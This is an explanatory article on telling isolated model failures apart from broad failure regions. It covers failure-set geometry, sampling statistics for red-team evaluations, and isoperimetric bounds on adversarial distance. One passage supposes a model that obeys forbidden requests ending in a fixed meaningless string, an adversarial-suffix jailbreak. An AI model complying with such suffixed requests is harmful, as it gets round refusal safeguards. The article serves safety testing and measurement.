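# Telling isolated model failures apart from broad regions of failure

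## What it means for a failure to be isolated or part of a region

Testers look for inputs that make an AI model, such as an image classifier or a chatbot, produce a wrong or harmful output. They either run the model on a large collection of inputs or attack it, which means deliberately searching for an input that makes it fail. When they find one, they know that the model can fail, but they don't yet know whether the failure is isolated, with the model handling all nearby inputs correctly, or part of a region, a large group of related inputs that all fail in the same way.

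Developers need to know whether a failure is isolated or part of a region because this affects whether fixing the model's behaviour on that one input is enough, and whether users who aren't looking for failures will run into it.

Researchers have disagreed about whether failures are isolated or part of a region since the first work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a model err. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) recounts both sides. Szegedy and colleagues argued in 2013 that such inputs lie in improbable pockets scattered densely through the space of images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued a year later that they fill broad, contiguous regions of that space. The question is difficult partly because "isolated" and "broad" each combine several properties.

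### The failure set and its regions

Software engineers developed most of the vocabulary before neural networks became common. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a guide for the European Space Agency, treats every possible input as a point in an input space. For a program that reads two numbers, the space is a plane; for one that reads an image with a million pixel values, it has a million dimensions. An input distribution assigns each point its probability of occurring. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) labels every point a success or a failure. The failures make up the failure set, and the failure probability is the sum of their probabilities.

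A model's failure probability is defined only relative to an input distribution. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, whose users experience very different reliability from the same code because they use it so differently.

Often a score function also measures how close an input comes to failing. For an image classifier, the score could be the margin by which the correct label beats the highest-scoring wrong label, with a margin below zero counting as a failure. Unlike a pass/fail result, a score shows which passing inputs nearly failed.

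A failure region is a connected part of the failure set, meaning that one can move between any two of its points without leaving the region. The software literature uses the term differently. Frankl and colleagues define a failure region as the set of failing inputs that a single change to the program fixes. This links each region to a repair, but the number of regions then depends on who makes the repairs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that one tester may need a series of fixes where another needs only one better-informed fix. Connectedness doesn't depend on the repairer, but it requires a definition of closeness between inputs, which is a real difficulty for text.

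Two models can have the same failure probability even if one fails in a single region and the other in many tiny, scattered ones. Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from a square with sides of length 1. The first model's failure set is a disc of radius 0.1. The second's is 10,000 discs of radius 0.001, spread over the square in an even grid. Both sets cover 3.14% of the square, so a user who sends 100 random inputs has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure with either model.

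The local failure rate is the share of points within a given distance of a failing input that also fail. It distinguishes an isolated failure from one inside a broad region. Within a distance of 0.01, 81% of failing points in the disc have only failures around them, while only about 3% of the points around the centre of a dot fail. At a distance of 0.0001, 81% of failing points in the dots are also surrounded entirely by failures, so whether a failure counts as isolated depends on the distance chosen.

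Repairing a model around one known failure is enough only if that failure is isolated and there are few others like it. Suppose a developer retrains the model so that every input within 0.01 of a known failure passes. This removes 1% of the failure set if the known failure is well inside the disc, but only about 0.03% if it is one of the dots. The repair achieves less for the isolated failure because thousands like it remain. In adversarial training, a team of attackers finds bad inputs and developers train the model until those inputs are harmless. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the same worry about this method, that users may still come upon bad inputs the attackers never considered.

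### Four separate questions

In ordinary talk, people conflate four questions about a failure set: how probable the failures are, how far they extend, whether two given failures are connected, and how many separate regions exist. The answer to one does not always determine the answers to the others, as a few more shapes in the same square show.

| Failure set in the unit square | Failure probability | Width of the widest region | Number of regions |
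|---|---|---|---|
| One disc, radius 0.1 | 3.14% | 0.2 | 1 |
| The same disc, where only one input in 10,000 lands | 0.01% | 0.2 | 1 |
| A strip from side to side, 0.0314 thick | 3.14% | 1 | 1 |
| Two discs, radius 0.071, centres 0.5 apart | 3.14% | 0.14 | 2 |
| The same two discs, joined by a thread | 3.14% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 10,000 dots, radius 0.001 | 3.14% | 0.002 | 10,000 |

Only the input distribution changes in the second row, and the probability falls by a factor of 300 while the geometry stays the same. The strip is also a single region and has the same probability as the disc, but it extends five times as far.

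If the thread that joins the two regions into one is a millionth of a unit wide, it adds less than a millionth to the failure probability, and a tester drawing random inputs would need close to three million of them to expect a single hit on it. Two failures can therefore be connected only by a thread that hardly any input reaches, so a proof that they are connected is weak evidence that the space between them is dangerous.

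Whether two failures are connected is also a separate question from how many regions there are. If the failure set consists of three separate discs, A, B and C, adding a thread of failures from A to B leaves two regions, and so does adding one from B to C, but failures in A and B are connected only in the first case. A tester can know that two failures share a region without knowing how many other regions exist. The number of regions is a poor guide to risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that the contributions of different software faults to unreliability vary by several orders of magnitude, so one region may matter more than all the others together.

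A single number cannot fully describe a region's extent, because the region may be thick in some directions and very thin in others, as is normal in a space of a million dimensions. Ma and colleagues give a related example of two points that standard measures of crowding cannot tell apart, because each has 50 neighbours at the same average distance. The number of neighbours grows with distance faster around one point than around the other, just as it grows faster on a sheet of points than along a line. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures this growth, and they estimated it at about 4.4 for the first point and 1.5 for the second. Their neighbours are data points rather than failures, but a local failure rate is also an average, so it too loses information about direction.

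### Closeness between texts

All of this assumed a plane, where distance is already defined and one can move continuously between any two points. Prompts, the texts that people send to a language model, have neither property. For example, there is nothing halfway between two sentences that differ by one word. We can still call two failing prompts connected in a weaker sense if a chain of failing prompts leads from one to the other in small steps. Somebody has to choose what counts as small, and allowing larger steps can merge regions that would otherwise be separate.

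The simplest way to measure how close two prompts are is to count the edits between them. A prompt of 200 characters has 18,800 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one printable character, and nearly all of them are typing errors. Paraphrases are closer to what people care about, because they change the wording but keep the request the same. A third option uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Closeness is then the distance or angle between the lists. Finally, one can rate prompts on descriptive scales and call two prompts close if their ratings are similar. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) maps failures in roughly this way, and reports a nearly universal plateau of vulnerability for Llama-3-8B and a fragmented landscape for GPT-OSS-20B.

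Whether a failure counts as isolated can depend on which part of the input we vary. Suppose a model complies with forbidden requests whenever they end in one particular string of meaningless characters. If any character in the string changes, the model refuses, so the failure is isolated under edits to the string. But if the string stays the same and the request changes, the model still complies, so the failure covers the whole set of forbidden requests.

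Whether failures look isolated can depend on how they are grouped. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that keep the same logic but change details such as object names or layout. Each model answered every prompt six times. For the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one failing prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six tries, so the failures look isolated among close variants. But 73% of the wrong answers are errors of visual perception, so the failures are broad when grouped by skill.

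Rare failures scattered purely by chance would also mostly hit one prompt per family, so the share of single misses is less striking than it seems. If each prompt failed independently 5% of the time, 92% of the families with a failure would have exactly one. The correlation within families is more informative. Kelly and colleagues put it at 0.09 to 0.20 for those 12 models. Where 5% of prompts fail overall, that implies a sibling of a failing prompt fails roughly 14% to 24% of the time. Most siblings pass, but they fail around three to five times as often as the average prompt. These failures are errors of competence rather than harmful behaviour. The siblings are also not a random sample of nearby prompts, because the team kept only variants that at least one of seven models had already failed.

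Whether a model fails depends on the kind of change made to a prompt as well as its size. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 mathematics problems with seven types of change, including paraphrase, typing noise, formatting and irrelevant context, each applied at increasing severity, which gave 4,473 tests. The severity at which a model broke down differed between types of change. A single "distance to failure" for a prompt would hide these differences by averaging over them.

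An overall failure rate also doesn't show how a model behaves on prompts similar to those it fails on. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied a different failure, the refusal of harmless requests. They built a corpus of about 10,000 prompts in clusters of paraphrases and compared every refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost identical shares, 4.65% and 4.66%. On the study's index of local contradiction, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severe cases, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The index combines differences in token embeddings, in predicted probabilities and in the model's uncertainty, so it is not a local failure rate, and a refused prompt with no really close accepted neighbour can also score high. Still, the two models are close to a real example of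 the disc and the dots, with almost the same frequency of failure but quite different surroundings.

### When the answer itself is random

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can yield a safe reply one time and a harmful one the next. Each prompt therefore has a probability of failure, the per-prompt failure probability, and the input space no longer divides cleanly into passes and failures. Defining a failure set requires a threshold, such as including all prompts that fail at least half the time. Lowering the threshold to 1% can only add prompts to the set, which widens regions and merges some that were separate. The per-prompt failure probability acts as a score function, and the number of regions a model has may depend on the threshold chosen.

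With few samples per prompt, randomness can also make a broad region of failure look like isolated failures. Suppose 20 paraphrases of one request each have a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer. If we sample one answer to each, on average two prompts fail and the other 18 pass. The two failures look isolated, even though all 20 prompts are equally likely to fail. Running the test again exposes the mistake, since different prompts fail. Six tries per prompt would not fully solve the problem, because a prompt with a 10% failure probability passes all six 53% of the time. In the experiments of Kelly and colleagues, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

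The two probabilities are easy to confuse in published results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through an example from the documentation of Anthropic's Claude 2 model. Evaluators sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported four prompts (1.2%) on which an answer was worse than a standard refusal. The share of answers that were harmful is closer to what a user experiences, but it cannot be calculated from the report. On one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled answers went wrong.

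The second threshold is the point at which a person or program judges an answer harmful enough to count as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to test it, and compares eight ways of judging harm on identical outputs. The choice of judge and cutoff changed which answers counted as failures, and therefore the measured rate of successful attacks. In one comparison, it also changed which of two models appeared more robust.

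### Failures found by search and failures found by sampling

Finding a failure by search shows that it exists but gives almost no information about the size of the failure set. Suppose the entire failure set is one dot with a probability of one in a trillion. Random testing will not find it in any realistic number of tests. A search that follows the score function downhill towards failure may reach it in a few hundred steps, and may take about as many to reach a disc with a probability of 3%.

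Frankl and colleagues draw this distinction between debug testing, which looks for failures, and operational testing, which draws inputs with the probabilities of actual use. If testers select inputs any other way, their chance of hitting a failure bears "no necessary relation" to the chance of failure in use. For autonomous vehicles and similar systems, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, likewise treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. A search for a failure can also stop too early to count regions. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that such searches aim at a single failure or a single type of failure, while a system may have several.

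A failure found in a random sample is stronger evidence of how often the model fails. One failure in 300 random draws gives a 90% confidence interval for the failure probability of roughly 0.02% to 1.6%, which is wide but excludes one in a trillion. The failure is also likely to come from the region that matters most, the one users will run into, because a random failure falls in each region in proportion to that region's probability.

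Attackers can also produce failure rates, provided it is clear what the rates describe. The Alignment Research Center proposes treating a red team as a process that generates inputs, and asking how likely that process is to produce a catastrophic one. The answer is a failure probability relative to the red team's own input distribution. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) similarly argues that published attack success rates estimate something definite only if a threat model specifies a distribution over attacks and what counts as success. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial.

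None of these rates applies to ordinary use without a further assumption. Kaur's argument needs only one region of failure that test inputs almost never enter and users' inputs almost always do. A model can then pass the test and almost certainly fail in deployment. Kaur also found evidence of a gap between tests and use. In a comparison of two standard collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only everyday traffic, and real attackers may write prompts much more like the tests.

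### The arithmetic of plain sampling

The failure probability p can be estimated by running the model on N inputs drawn at random from the input distribution and dividing the number of failures by N. The standard deviation of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing that by p gives the relative error, which is about 1/√(Np) when p is small.

Np is the expected number of failures, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the sample contains. A hundred expected failures give a relative error of about 10%. Reaching that number takes 10,000 draws if p is one in a hundred and 100 million if p is one in a million. Rare-event methods such as splitting and importance sampling exist to reduce the number of draws needed when p is that small.

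Often the sample contains no failures. If the true probability of failure is p, then N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/N at 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. With 300 clean trials the limit is 1%. With 520, the size of one widely used set of harmful requests, Kaur calculates 0.57%. The rule came into AI testing from medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts how Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed there in 1983 that seeing no events does not show the risk to be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard exact interval has a lower limit of zero when no sample is harmful, so a clean result does not show the risk to be positive either. A clean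 result therefore does little to rule out rare harms. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand still has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

These formulas assume independent draws, but broad failure regions undermine that assumption. If a test set contains groups of related prompts that tend to fail together, the tenth paraphrase in a group adds less information than the first. The usual correction divides N by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, as Kaur notes, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

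Even a perfect estimate of p answers only the first of the four questions. In the unit square, 300 random draws produce about nine failures whether the failure set is the disc or the dots. Plotting those failures distinguishes the two cases, because they cluster together for the disc and spread across the square for the dots. But if p were one in a million, 300 draws would almost certainly produce no failures to plot. A tester who already has one failing input learns more about its surroundings by sampling close to it.

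## Theorems linking how often a model fails to how near its failures lie

For some input distributions, the probability of failure limits how far most inputs can be from a failure, though it does not show where the failures are. If an image classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of a photograph, then most of the other noisy copies must lie very close to an input it misclassifies, whatever the model. Mathematicians proved the theorem behind this in the 1970s, and by 2018 researchers were using results of this kind to explain adversarial examples. The theorem also gives indirect evidence about the shape of the failure region, because scattered failures would lie even closer to most inputs than the theorem requires.

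### The distance to a flat boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, take one correctly classified image and add Gaussian noise (an independent normal random number with standard deviation s) to each pixel value. They assume that the noise never changes the correct label. The input distribution consists of the noisy copies of this image, and m is the share of them that the model gets wrong.

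Suppose the model is linear, so that a flat boundary separates the inputs that pass from those that fail. The failure set is then a half-space, meaning everything on one side of the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part is a single normal random number with standard deviation s. If the boundary lies at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−d/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Setting this equal to m and solving for d gives

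d = −s Φ⁻¹(m).

The inverse function Φ⁻¹(m) is negative when m is below one half, so the distance is positive. Structural engineers use the same geometry in their reliability index.

With m = 0.01 and s = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(m) is about −2.33 and the nearest failure lies at a distance of 0.23. This distance does not depend on the number of pixel values, n, but the noise has a typical length of s√n. With three values, that length is 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, have 3,072 values, which gives a typical length of 5.54. The nearest failure is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy, but random noise still misses the failure set 99% of the time because almost all of its length runs parallel to the boundary.

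The distance grows very slowly as failures become rarer. It doubles from 0.23 to 0.47 only when the failure probability falls from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

### Why no failure set can keep farther away

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula may not hold for them. For a failure set of any shape whose probability m under the noise is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest failure is at most −s Φ⁻¹(m). The median distance equals this bound when the failure set is a half-space.

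This follows from how the failure set grows when we add every point within some distance r of it. The probability added at each small step depends on how much boundary the set has where noisy copies are common. A half-space has the least boundary for its probability, just as a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area. Any dent, hole or split adds boundary, so the set grows faster. By the inequality in its usual form, a set of probability m grows to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + r/s). This bound reaches one half when r = −s Φ⁻¹(m), so at least half of all noisy copies lie within that distance of a failure.

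The inequality limits how far the noisy copies are from the nearest failure, but not how far the original image is. Suppose a model fails on exactly the 1% of noisy copies with the longest noise vectors. In the CIFAR-10 example, the failure nearest to the original image is then 5.7 away, although the median noisy copy is only 0.17 from a failure. The half-space formula is therefore a prediction when applied to the original image, and experiments can refute it.

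*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, gives the matching result for inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. Among failure sets of the same size, the one that keeps the average point farthest away is a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut removes from the sphere. If the failure probability is m and the sphere is in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest failure is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − m)/√n, which is 0.10 for a failure probability of 1% in 500 dimensions. Almost all the surface of such a sphere lies close to the equator, so even a cap that holds only 1% of the surface has to reach nearly to the equator.

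### How close trained networks come to the limit

Nobody can compute the exact distance to the nearest failure for a large network. Both teams estimated it with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes an input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error.

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise scale at which 1% of noisy copies fail and compared it with the distance to the nearest failure the attack could find. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and tested models trained ordinarily, on noisy images or adversarially. Most images lay close to the line that the half-space formula predicts. The adversarially trained model deviated most, with failures farther away than predicted. To test the inequality itself, the team made 1,000 noisy copies of each image, attacked every copy and took the median distance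 to a failure. In all five models, this median was close to the theoretical limit.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. They estimated each network's failure probability by testing a million random points, and its average distance to the nearest failure by running attacks from 100 points. For all three designs, the largest of which had eight layers and 29 million parameters, the distances came close to those for a spherical cap with the same failure probability.

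Ford and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices through the space of images. Each slice passes through an original image, a failure found with random noise and a failure found by attack. In the CIFAR-10 slice, the model labelled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog" at s = 0.04. The attack found a failure at a distance of 0.159, while the printed prediction was 0.081. The formula gives 0.115 for that s and failure rate, and 0.081 corresponds to a rate of 2.1%, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong. In the ImageNet slice, the model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle" at s = 0.08. The attack found a failure at a distance of 0.189, while the prediction was 0.246.

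An attack that could aim at any wrong label found a much closer failure for the panda, at a distance of 0.024, which the model labeled "indri", a kind of lemur. A half-space starting at that distance would contain 38% of the noisy copies. Either the model mislabels noisy copies of this panda very often, or the region behind the closest failure is far smaller than a half-space.

In both slices, the random failure and the attack's failure lay in one connected part of the failure set, whose edge looked almost straight. A slice can prove that two failures are connected, but parts that look separate in the slice may join outside it. Theorems on connected decision regions address that problem directly. Other slices by Ford and colleagues are less simple. In one, drawn through two random failures, the boundary does not come near the original image. In another, the attack's failure and the random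 failure have different wrong labels.

### What the distances suggest about shape

These comparisons, which Ford and colleagues used to explain why adversarial examples exist, also bear on whether failures are scattered. The table shows four failure sets, each with a probability of 1% under noise with s = 0.1.

| Failure set | Distance from the original image | Median distance from a noisy copy | Number of regions |
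|---|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Two half-spaces on opposite sides | 0.26 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 50 half-spaces in perpendicular directions | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Parallel sheets 0.0001 thick, one every 0.01 | at most 0.005 | 0.002 | many |

If the failures were finely scattered, like the sheets, the distance from a noisy copy to the nearest failure would be about a hundredth of the limit. Measured distances close to the limit therefore suggest that most of the failure probability lies in one or a few large, compact regions.

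The evidence cannot show how many separate regions the failures form. Splitting one half-space into two opposite ones shortens the median distance by only 18%, which is easy to miss on a plot where images differ widely. For example, one network that Gilmer and colleagues trained squares its internal signals, so it treats every input x exactly like its opposite, −x. Each failure therefore has a matching failure on the opposite side of the sphere, and the failure set cannot be a single cap. The measured distances for this design were still close to the limit.

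Another of their networks shows that a small difference in distance can correspond to a large difference in failure probability. It made no errors on 10 million random points from the inner sphere, so by the rule of three its failure probability there is at most about three in 10 million. A cap with that probability would lie 0.22 away from the average point. The attack found failures at an average distance of 0.18, only slightly closer, but a cap at that distance would contain about three points in 100,000, roughly a hundred times as many as the network can plausibly get wrong. The failure set therefore lies close to most of the sphere while occupying far less of it than a cap at the same average distance would.

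The most recent measurements also suggest that the boundary near an image is not a single flat surface. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the nearest point where the label changes, then for the nearest in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. If there were only one flat boundary, the second search would find nothing, because every direction perpendicular to the first would run parallel to the boundary. Instead, the distance grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, and random directions in between usually led to a nearby boundary too. Paiton and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the view that adversarial examples are isolated. Their distances exclude directions that reached the limits of valid pixel values before reaching a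 boundary, which were up to 60% of the random directions for the ordinarily trained network.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Fifty perpendicular half-spaces would put the nearest failure 1.5 times as far from the original image as the formula predicts, and the ratio in the frog example is 1.4. The half-spaces overlap, so together they form one connected region that surrounds the image on many sides. Being close to the limit is therefore much stronger evidence that the failures are not finely scattered than that they form a single half-space.

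Ford and colleagues also found more direct evidence that failures share a direction, though only for one image. They averaged many failures they had found with random noise. Each lay about 2.8 from the original image, but their average lay only 0.33 away, and the model still got it wrong. If the failures had pointed in unrelated directions, averaging would have largely cancelled them out, leaving noise too weak to fool the model.

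### Failures that the attack overlooks

An attack can only give an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, because it follows the slope of a score function and an isolated failure may have no slope leading to it. Suppose half of a 1% failure set is a half-space and the other half consists of scattered, isolated failures that the attack never finds. The attack would report a median distance of about 0.26, slightly above the theoretical maximum of 0.23. A result above the maximum proves that the attack missed something, but an excess this small could be mistaken for estimation error. If the isolated failures had a total probability of one in a million, missing them would have no visible effect on the comparison. The measured distances therefore describe where most of the failure probability lies and cannot rule out additional isolated failures.

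A rigorous version of the argument would need a theorem that any set close to the limit is nearly a half-space. *Robustness of the Gaussian concentration inequality and the Brunn-Minkowski inequality* (Barchiesi and Julin, 2016) proves one that holds in any number of dimensions, but its constants are too small for practical use. A half-space of probability 1% covers half of the noisy copies when expanded by 0.23. Any other failure set of the same probability, expanded by the same distance, must cover more than half, but even for a set as unlike a half-space as possible, the theorem guarantees an excess of only about 5 × 10⁻²³, which no experiment could detect. Barchiesi and Julin do not regard the constants as the best possible.

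Theoretical computer scientists have since developed more practical tools. *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (2026) builds on a related theorem to test whether an unknown set is a half-space. One step draws random members of the set, checks whether other points belong to it, and estimates how often random noise moves points across the boundary. The number of draws in this step depends on the desired accuracy, not on the dimension or the size of the set. For a model that rarely fails, the hard part would be obtaining random members of the failure set.

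An average over the whole boundary can still hide a few isolated points. The learning algorithm in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) limits both the average sensitivity to noise and an "isolation probability", the chance of drawing a point whose label changes under almost any small random disturbance.

### From artificial noise to natural images

When testers add Gaussian noise to an image, they choose the input distribution, so the inequality applies almost exactly. But they don't control how natural images are distributed. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested whether real classes of images are spread out as widely as theorems of this kind assume. They fitted a box around each class and found that the box's volume shrinks at least exponentially as the number of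 pixel values grows. With the values they measured, a well-known theorem's lower limit on the probability of a nearby failure is negative and therefore uninformative.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues nevertheless found that attacks became easier at higher resolution when they trained 192 networks on images of the same subjects at four sizes. For one classifier of vegetable seeds, the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold as image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The total length of the change still doubled, from about 0.15 to 0.29, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Failures therefore moved closer relative to the size of the input, as the half-space formula would suggest, but the team leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

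Earlier work had found that failures need not lie as close to natural images as they do. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the inequality to Gaussian distributions that are stretched in some directions. For ordinary distance, the failure set that lies farthest away is a half-space facing the direction of greatest spread. They estimated that an imperfect classifier could have no failures within a change of 8/255 per pixel value for more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas one of the more robust networks in a 2026 comparison achieved this for 71%.

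Short distances to failures also don't point to scattered failures if the distribution is stretched, meaning that inputs vary more in some directions than in others. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the images and lies an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network failed with probability 0.7%, and its failures lay at an average distance of only 1.3. This shorter distance doesn't show that the network's failures are scattered, because a half-space can be even closer. One that faced a direction in which the digits hardly vary contained 0.01% of the images and lay at an average distance of 0.084.

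Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a rival explanation for why failures are so near. For each class, they sampled the region where a network is more than 90% confident by starting from random noise images and changing them until the network reached that confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples for one class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while photographs of one class varied in about 10. They argue that a region extending in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, and these regions lay farther from random images.

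The two measurements in that study partly overlap. If a region is close to every starting point, the samples keep most of their original noise, and this alone makes them vary in nearly all dimensions. The measured distances are also upper limits. A half-space extends in every dimension however far away it is, so the number of dimensions does not determine how probable failures are or how many regions they form.

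Other theorems show that nearby errors need not reflect the shape of a failure set. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives limits on robustness that apply to every classifier, including one that makes no errors on ordinary inputs. If the classes lie close enough together, an attacker can move many inputs from one class to another whatever model is used. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetric inequalities to image networks with random, untrained weights.

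None of these results covers text. A tester could add Gaussian noise to a prompt's embeddings, and the inequality would hold for the resulting points. But most of those points would not correspond to any sequence of words, so the nearest failure might be something no user could type. Similar theorems exist for inputs made of many independently drawn parts, where distance is the number of parts that differ. Those theorems do not carry over to real prompts either, because the words of a prompt depend heavily on one another.

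## Experiments that sample around one known failure

A tester who has found one failing input can measure the local failure rate by making many slightly altered copies of it, running the model on each and calculating the share that still fail. Researchers first did this with images, to find out whether adversarial examples are isolated points or belong to wide regions. They later counted the directions in which failures lie and estimated the number of dimensions around them.

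### The dispute over pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. They likened the pockets of very rare failures they found to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number. They also compared these changes with random noise on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel value made one small network misclassify every image. Gaussian noise caused no errors in the same network at a standard deviation of 0.1, and errors on only 5% of images at 0.3.

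This comparison cannot distinguish pockets from broad regions. A change of 0.058 in each of 784 pixel values has a length of 1.6, which is 16 times the standard deviation of the weaker noise. The half-space formula implies that noise that weak would essentially never cross a flat boundary at that distance, even if every input behind the boundary failed.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the rational-number analogy with a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. It would make no errors on randomly drawn real numbers, although there are failures arbitrarily close to each of them. The analogy also lacks a mechanism, because nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

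Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks fail because they behave almost linearly. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the n weights have an average size of m, changing every pixel value by a tiny ε in the most harmful direction shifts the total by εmn, which can be large when n is large. Any large enough change that points even partly in this direction then causes a failure, so the failures fill a broad region.

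One experiment moved an image of a 4 by varying amounts along a single direction, and the wrong labels persisted over a long, unbroken range. This shows how far the failures extend along one line through one image. Failures at the far end of the line are weaker evidence, because the images there become meaningless and have no correct label.

Their evidence from other models is less direct but covers many images. They gave adversarial images made for a deep network to a simple linear classifier. When both models made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Tiny, randomly scattered pockets of failure would be unlikely to coincide in two separately trained models.

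### Failure rates at several noise scales

Sampling around the failure tests the two views more directly than sampling around the original image. Suppose a failure lies at depth d behind a flat boundary and a tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. By the half-space formula, a noisy copy still fails with probability Φ(d/s), which is 69% when d = 0.05 and s = 0.1. The probability is 50% at every noise scale for a point on the boundary, and almost zero for an isolated failure.

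The table shows how the rate changes with the noise scale for several shapes, in an image with 3,072 pixel values.

| Surroundings of the failure | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space, failure 0.05 deep | 100% | 69% | 52% |
| Half-space, failure on the boundary | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sheet 0.1 thick, failure in the middle | 100% | 38% | 4% |
| Corner formed by ten perpendicular boundaries, failure 0.05 from each | 100% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
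| Ball of radius 1, failure at the centre | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ball of radius 0.001, failure at the centre | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A low rate at one scale does not prove that a failure is isolated, although a rate well below 50% does rule out a half-space. The corner extends without limit, yet only 2.5% of copies fail at s = 0.1, because a copy fails only if it stays on the failing side of all ten boundaries. The ball of radius 1 looks solid at s = 0.01 but isolated at s = 0.1, where the noise moves a typical copy 5.5 away from the centre.

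Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, ran this test on three classifiers: a linear one and a convolutional network for MNIST, and OverFeat, a large network for ImageNet photographs. They made 125 adversarial images for each classifier and added noise whose variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial change. They classified 100 noisy copies of each image at each noise level. The wrong labels disappeared completely only when the noise was considerably stronger than the adversarial change. The failures were therefore not isolated at the scale of that change, although the labels of the original, correctly classified images were much more stable.

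These averages hide large differences between individual failures. In almost every OverFeat experiment with noise of the same variance as the original change, either all the copies of an image kept its label or all of them switched. An average rate of 50% could therefore come from a mixture of robust and fragile failures. The fragile failures cannot lie behind a single flat boundary unless the copies that switched received another wrong label. The results for individual images don't rule this out, because they show only whether the label stayed the same.

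Weak noise returned more adversarial images to the correct label for the linear classifier than for the convolutional network, but strong noise returned fewer. This fits flat boundaries, where the failure rate drops quickly at first and then levels off.

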